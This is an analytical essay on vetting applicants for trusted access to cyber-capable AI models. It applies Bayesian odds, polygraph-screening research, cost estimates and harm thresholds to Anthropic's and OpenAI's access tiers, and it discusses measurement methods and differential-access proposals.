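Evidence multiplies the odds that an applicant is malicious by the probability that a malicious applicant would produce it, divided by the probability that an honest one would. If 54.5% of malicious applicants and 98% of honest ones pass an identity check, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.56, so odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 178. A check that both groups pass equally often doesn't change the odds, however difficult it is.

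Multiplying again for each further check works only if malicious applicants who passed the first check are no more likely than other malicious applicants to pass the second. That is rarely true in vetting, because someone with enough money and time can prepare an identity, a company and a professional record together.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer receives 20,000 applications, 200 of them from malicious applicants. Most of the 200 are opportunists, but 20 are well prepared. The pass rates in this example are invented.

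| Group | Applicants | Pass identity check | Pass professional evidence | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 19,800 | 98% | 85% | 16,493 | 3,307 |
| Opportunists | 180 | 50% | 10% | 9 | 171 |
| Well prepared | 20 | 95% | 95% | 18 | 2 |

Prepared attackers do better on professional evidence than honest applicants because they collect it with the requirements in mind. An honest firm may have little to show because it is new or because its contracts forbid it to share its reports.

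A developer that relied only on average pass rates would underestimate its false approvals. Of all 200 malicious applicants, 54.5% pass the identity check and 18.5% pass the professional one. Multiplying these rates gives 10.1%, or about 20 false approvals, but the actual number is 27. The estimate is too low because prepared attackers make up 10% of all malicious applicants but 17% of those who pass the identity check. Among that remaining group, the pass rate on the professional check is about 25%, not 18.5%.

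Vetting still cuts the odds that an applicant is malicious here from 1 in 99 to about 1 in 610. But nearly all of the improvement comes from removing opportunists, and two thirds of the remaining malicious users are well prepared.

Honest applicants are refused at a high rate, one in six. The professional check causes 2,911 of those refusals, while stopping 81 opportunists and, on average, one prepared attacker.

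If 40 of the 200 were well prepared instead of 20, false approvals would rise from 27 to 44, even though the base rate and every pass rate stayed the same. No developer knows how many are well prepared, so nobody should quote a false approval rate to a decimal place.

### What the polygraph table shows

The same arithmetic applies when governments screen their own staff for spies. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council review for the US National Academies, used a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed a test more accurate than the research supported and calculated the results at two settings of that test.

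| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail for each spy caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 200 |
| Lenient | 2 | 39 | 8 | About 20 |

The spies and the prepared attackers in the worked example have the same base rate, one in 1,000. The example's two checks catch only one prepared attacker in ten, a smaller share than the polygraph catches of spies at its lenient setting. This comparison doesn't justify using polygraphs, which the Council judged too inaccurate for screening federal employees, but it does show that even many good documents reveal little about the applicants who matter most.

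The base rate affects these results more than the test's accuracy does. The National Research Council calculated that if half of the people taking one moderately accurate test were guilty, 81% of those who failed would be guilty. If only one in 1,000 were guilty, the figure would be 0.4%. An expensive check is therefore most useful when the reviewer already has a specific doubt about an applicant.

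False alarms also have lasting effects. At one point, the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of the officers were in effect suspended for years. The Council was equally worried about people who passed, because officials tended to treat them as cleared and might relax other precautions. An AI developer could make the same mistake by watching approved users less closely.

The Council recommended using a failed polygraph only to trigger further investigation, but it had no more accurate test to use next. Vetting has some more accurate follow-up tests. For example, a reviewer can call a client using contact details found independently, which tests something that certificates don't. Suppose, again using invented rates, that 97% of honest applicants and 60% of prepared attackers would pass such a call. Making this call for everyone approved in the example would stop seven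 of the 18 prepared attackers and wrongly refuse 495 honest applicants, or about 70 for each prepared attacker stopped, compared with roughly 2,900 for the professional check. A developer would have to measure the actual rates.

The National Research Council explains that requiring people to pass every test in a series catches more offenders but also fails more innocent people, and that overlap between the tests reduces the benefit. A third certificate would overlap heavily with the first two. If the developer adds the client call, it should consider dropping a check that overlaps with others, or let an applicant who fails one check offer other evidence.

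### What the evidence costs

The table gives rough estimates of what a small honest firm would spend if it had to obtain everything from scratch. The estimates use the prices in earlier sections and the evidence Anthropic requires, and could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

| Tier | Money | Time | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | $100 to $1,000, for a paid plan, security keys and a few hours' work | Days | A real name, a photo ID, perhaps a face scan, and the company's details |
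| Red Team Access, small-firm route | About $10,000, for two testers' certificates, controlled devices, background checks and staff time | A year, mostly waiting for the registration to age | Also the testers' qualifications and evidence of work for a client |
| Specialized Access | About $100,000, mostly for staff time and stronger controls | Probably years, to earn permission to test critical systems | Also a review involving the US government |

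OpenAI's Blue tier costs an individual about as much as Defense Access. The cost of its Red tier is hard to estimate because OpenAI doesn't publish a full list of the evidence it uses. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) puts the cost of the identity check itself at under $2 per user through commercial services.

An established testing firm has already done most of this in the course of its business, so applying may take it only a few days. A new firm has to do almost all of it from scratch.

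The Red Team requirements would stop nearly all opportunists. Organised criminals could easily afford $10,000, so the year's delay would be a bigger obstacle to them than the money. None of these sums would deter a state.

Whether an attacker tries to pass vetting also depends on the alternatives, and buying a finished exploit is much more expensive. The broker whose iPhone prices Pesoli and colleagues cite also offered up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit, about 300 times the estimate for Red Team Access. The comparison makes trusted access look like a better deal for an attacker than it is, because the broker was buying a working exploit, while an approved user would still have to find the flaw and build the exploit.

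Many attacks don't need a new exploit, so a criminal who can buy a working password has little reason to spend a year posing as a testing firm to get trusted access. In Verizon's 2025 figures, attackers got in through stolen credentials in 22% of breaches, through phishing in 16%, and by exploiting a vulnerability in 20%. Some of those vulnerabilities were already public.

People who are refused access can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) recounts that when commercial models refused to analyse material from the incident at Hugging Face, its team ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines. Attackers can do the same without showing anyone an ID, but they give up the strongest models. Vetting therefore denies them only the extra ability those models have. If open-weight models catch up within a few months, turning people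 away delays them by only that long.

### Setting the threshold by harm

A developer should refuse an applicant when the expected harm of approval is greater than the expected cost of refusal. In odds form, that means refusing when:

odds that the applicant is malicious > cost of a false rejection ÷ cost of a false approval

The cost of a false approval should include only the extra harm that trusted access makes possible, since an attacker could do some damage without it. Suppose wrongly refusing a firm costs $20,000 in lost work and slower repairs at its clients. This figure and the harm figures below are invented.

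| Tier | Extra harm from one false approval | Refuse if the odds are worse than | Average approved applicant in the worked example (1 to 610) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | $100,000 | 1 to 5 | Easily acceptable |
| Red Team Access | $10 million | 1 to 500 | Just acceptable |
| Specialized Access | $1 billion | 1 to 50,000 | Not acceptable |

On these numbers, many of the honest applicants who failed the professional check in the example should have received Defense Access. An applicant for Specialized Access would need further evidence that is about 80 times more likely to come from an honest firm than from a malicious one. No certificate or registration provides evidence nearly that strong against a prepared attacker.

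The developer can instead reduce the harm, for instance by approving one named job at a time. If this cut the expected harm from $1 billion to $20 million, the threshold would move to 1 to 1,000, and a few good phone calls might be enough to meet it. The National Research Council similarly pointed out that better controls on secrets at nuclear laboratories would reduce the damage from any spy whom screening missed.

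The Council advised against basing polygraph policy on a full cost-benefit analysis, because the numbers were too weak and people disagreed about what to value. The same caution applies here. The formula is useful for showing that one threshold can't suit all three tiers, and for making a developer state how much harm it thinks a wrongful refusal does, but it shouldn't be used to decide individual cases automatically.

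### Measuring whether vetting works

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes an error rate for its decisions. Four measures would help, and each has a different blind spot.

In an authorised test application, the developer arranges for someone to apply under a prepared cover story without telling the reviewers. The developer knows the correct decision in advance, which is rare in this field. Its lawyers should approve each test, the people involved should consent, and any access granted should stay switched off. Small numbers limit what the results can prove. Even if reviewers caught all 30 test applicants, the true pass rate for similar impostors could still be almost 10%. A realistic test of a well-prepared applicant might take a year to set up, so a developer could run only a few. Even a few may be enough to reveal a serious problem, for example if reviewers approved three applicants out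 of three.

Random re-review means investigating a sample of past decisions again, more thoroughly. It would reveal references nobody had called and documents nobody had checked, but it is a poor way to find attackers. A sample of 400 approved applicants from the worked example would contain no malicious ones more than half the time. The developer should sample refusals too, since about 380 of every 400 refused applicants in the example were honest. The second reviewer should decide before seeing the first decision, because the Council warned that examiners who see earlier results agree more often but are probably less accurate.

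A developer that offers appeals can easily count the share that succeed. A low success rate could mean that the original decisions were good, or that the refusal letters gave applicants no specific reasons to respond to. Many honest applicants will never appeal, particularly if they don't have time. The developer should therefore publish the number of refusals and appeals alongside the success rate.

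The rate of confirmed misuse per thousand users depends on how well the developer detects misuse, as well as on how well it vets users. In the example, 27 of 16,520 approved users are malicious, or 1.6 per thousand. If monitoring caught six of the nine opportunists and one of the 18 prepared attackers, the published rate would be 0.4. Better monitoring the next year would raise that rate and make the same vetting look worse.

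Undetected false approvals distort other estimates and decisions besides the total. Six of the seven people caught in that case were opportunists, so the developer would probably tighten the checks that opportunists fail, which would make approval harder for honest newcomers. It would also base its estimates of how malicious applicants behave, and the cover stories for its next test applications, on those same seven people. Re-reviewers trained on known cases would look for the wrong signs. The success rate on appeals would be misleading too, because the developer would count a prepared attacker who won an appeal as an honest applicant it had wrongly refused.

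Polygraph research has had this problem for decades. Field studies often lacked an independent way to establish who had lied, and the National Research Council concluded that these studies probably overstated the test's accuracy.

Comparing two sources of detection can give a rough estimate of how many malicious users were missed. Suppose monitoring identifies six malicious users, outside reports identify five, and two people are on both lists. If the sources were independent, the estimated total would be 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15, six more than the nine identified. Careful attackers tend to avoid both kinds of detection, so the real number is probably higher.

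### Proposals for differential access

Besides vetting users, a developer can choose whom to help first. Differential access means distributing a model's security capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. Its advocates would promote weak capabilities to everyone, release stronger ones to vetted users, and restrict the most dangerous to a few organisations. Anthropic's and OpenAI's tiers follow much the same pattern.

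Wybitul's version would check credentials request by request. Software would sort a model's answers into risk categories, and a user would need a particular credential for each sensitive category. Developers could begin by asking for credentials only where the model would otherwise refuse, so nobody would lose existing access. Wybitul acknowledges that linking names to requests creates a risk of surveillance, and that some certificates don't exist in every country. The proposal relies on credentials being hard to fake, which is less likely to be true for security testers than for laboratories that governments license to handle pathogens.

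The best evidence that early access helps defenders comes from Project Glasswing. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared large US technology companies that received Claude Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian ones that did not. Vulnerability disclosures more than doubled at the companies with access, relative to the others, and those companies fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited didn't change, so the share fell because the companies disclosed more flaws.

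This is encouraging, but companies in China and Russia work under different laws and may have had other reasons to disclose less. The study also covers only a few very large companies, so it can't show what would happen if a developer approved thousands of small ones. Outside researchers, who earn bounties, may have lost income. They reported about half as many flaws in the Glasswing companies' code, although they found more elsewhere and stayed in the market.

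Critics doubt that restrictions delay attackers for long. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites tests the UK AI Security Institute published in April, in which Mythos scored 68.6% on expert-level security tasks and another developer's model scored 71.4%. The paper accepts that restrictions delay attackers somewhat, but argues that they matter least to states and organised criminals, who already have the expertise. The argument is strong for those groups, but the test scores are weaker evidence that attackers in general can get the same help, because the other developer can also restrict its model.

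*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that a country's defenders can lose access to AI models through price, poor infrastructure or another state's export decision, while the country's enemies keep their tools. The US order of June 2026 cut off access for Anthropic's foreign customers. A government that depends on these models should at least keep an open-weight alternative ready, even if it is less capable.

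Price is the easiest of these barriers to lower. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over six months. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes a pilot that combines access with guided training for water utilities and for state, local and tribal governments. Training is important because a small utility may have no staff who can act on a list of 200 flaws.

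For the most dangerous capabilities, the developer or a government could run the tests itself and give defenders only the results. A water company, for example, would then not need its own vetted red team, but it would have to let the tester into sensitive systems. If the tester were an intelligence agency, the company might reasonably fear that the agency would keep some flaws secret for its own use. A written duty to report every finding to the company within a fixed number of days would ease that fear, though the company could do little to check that the report was complete.
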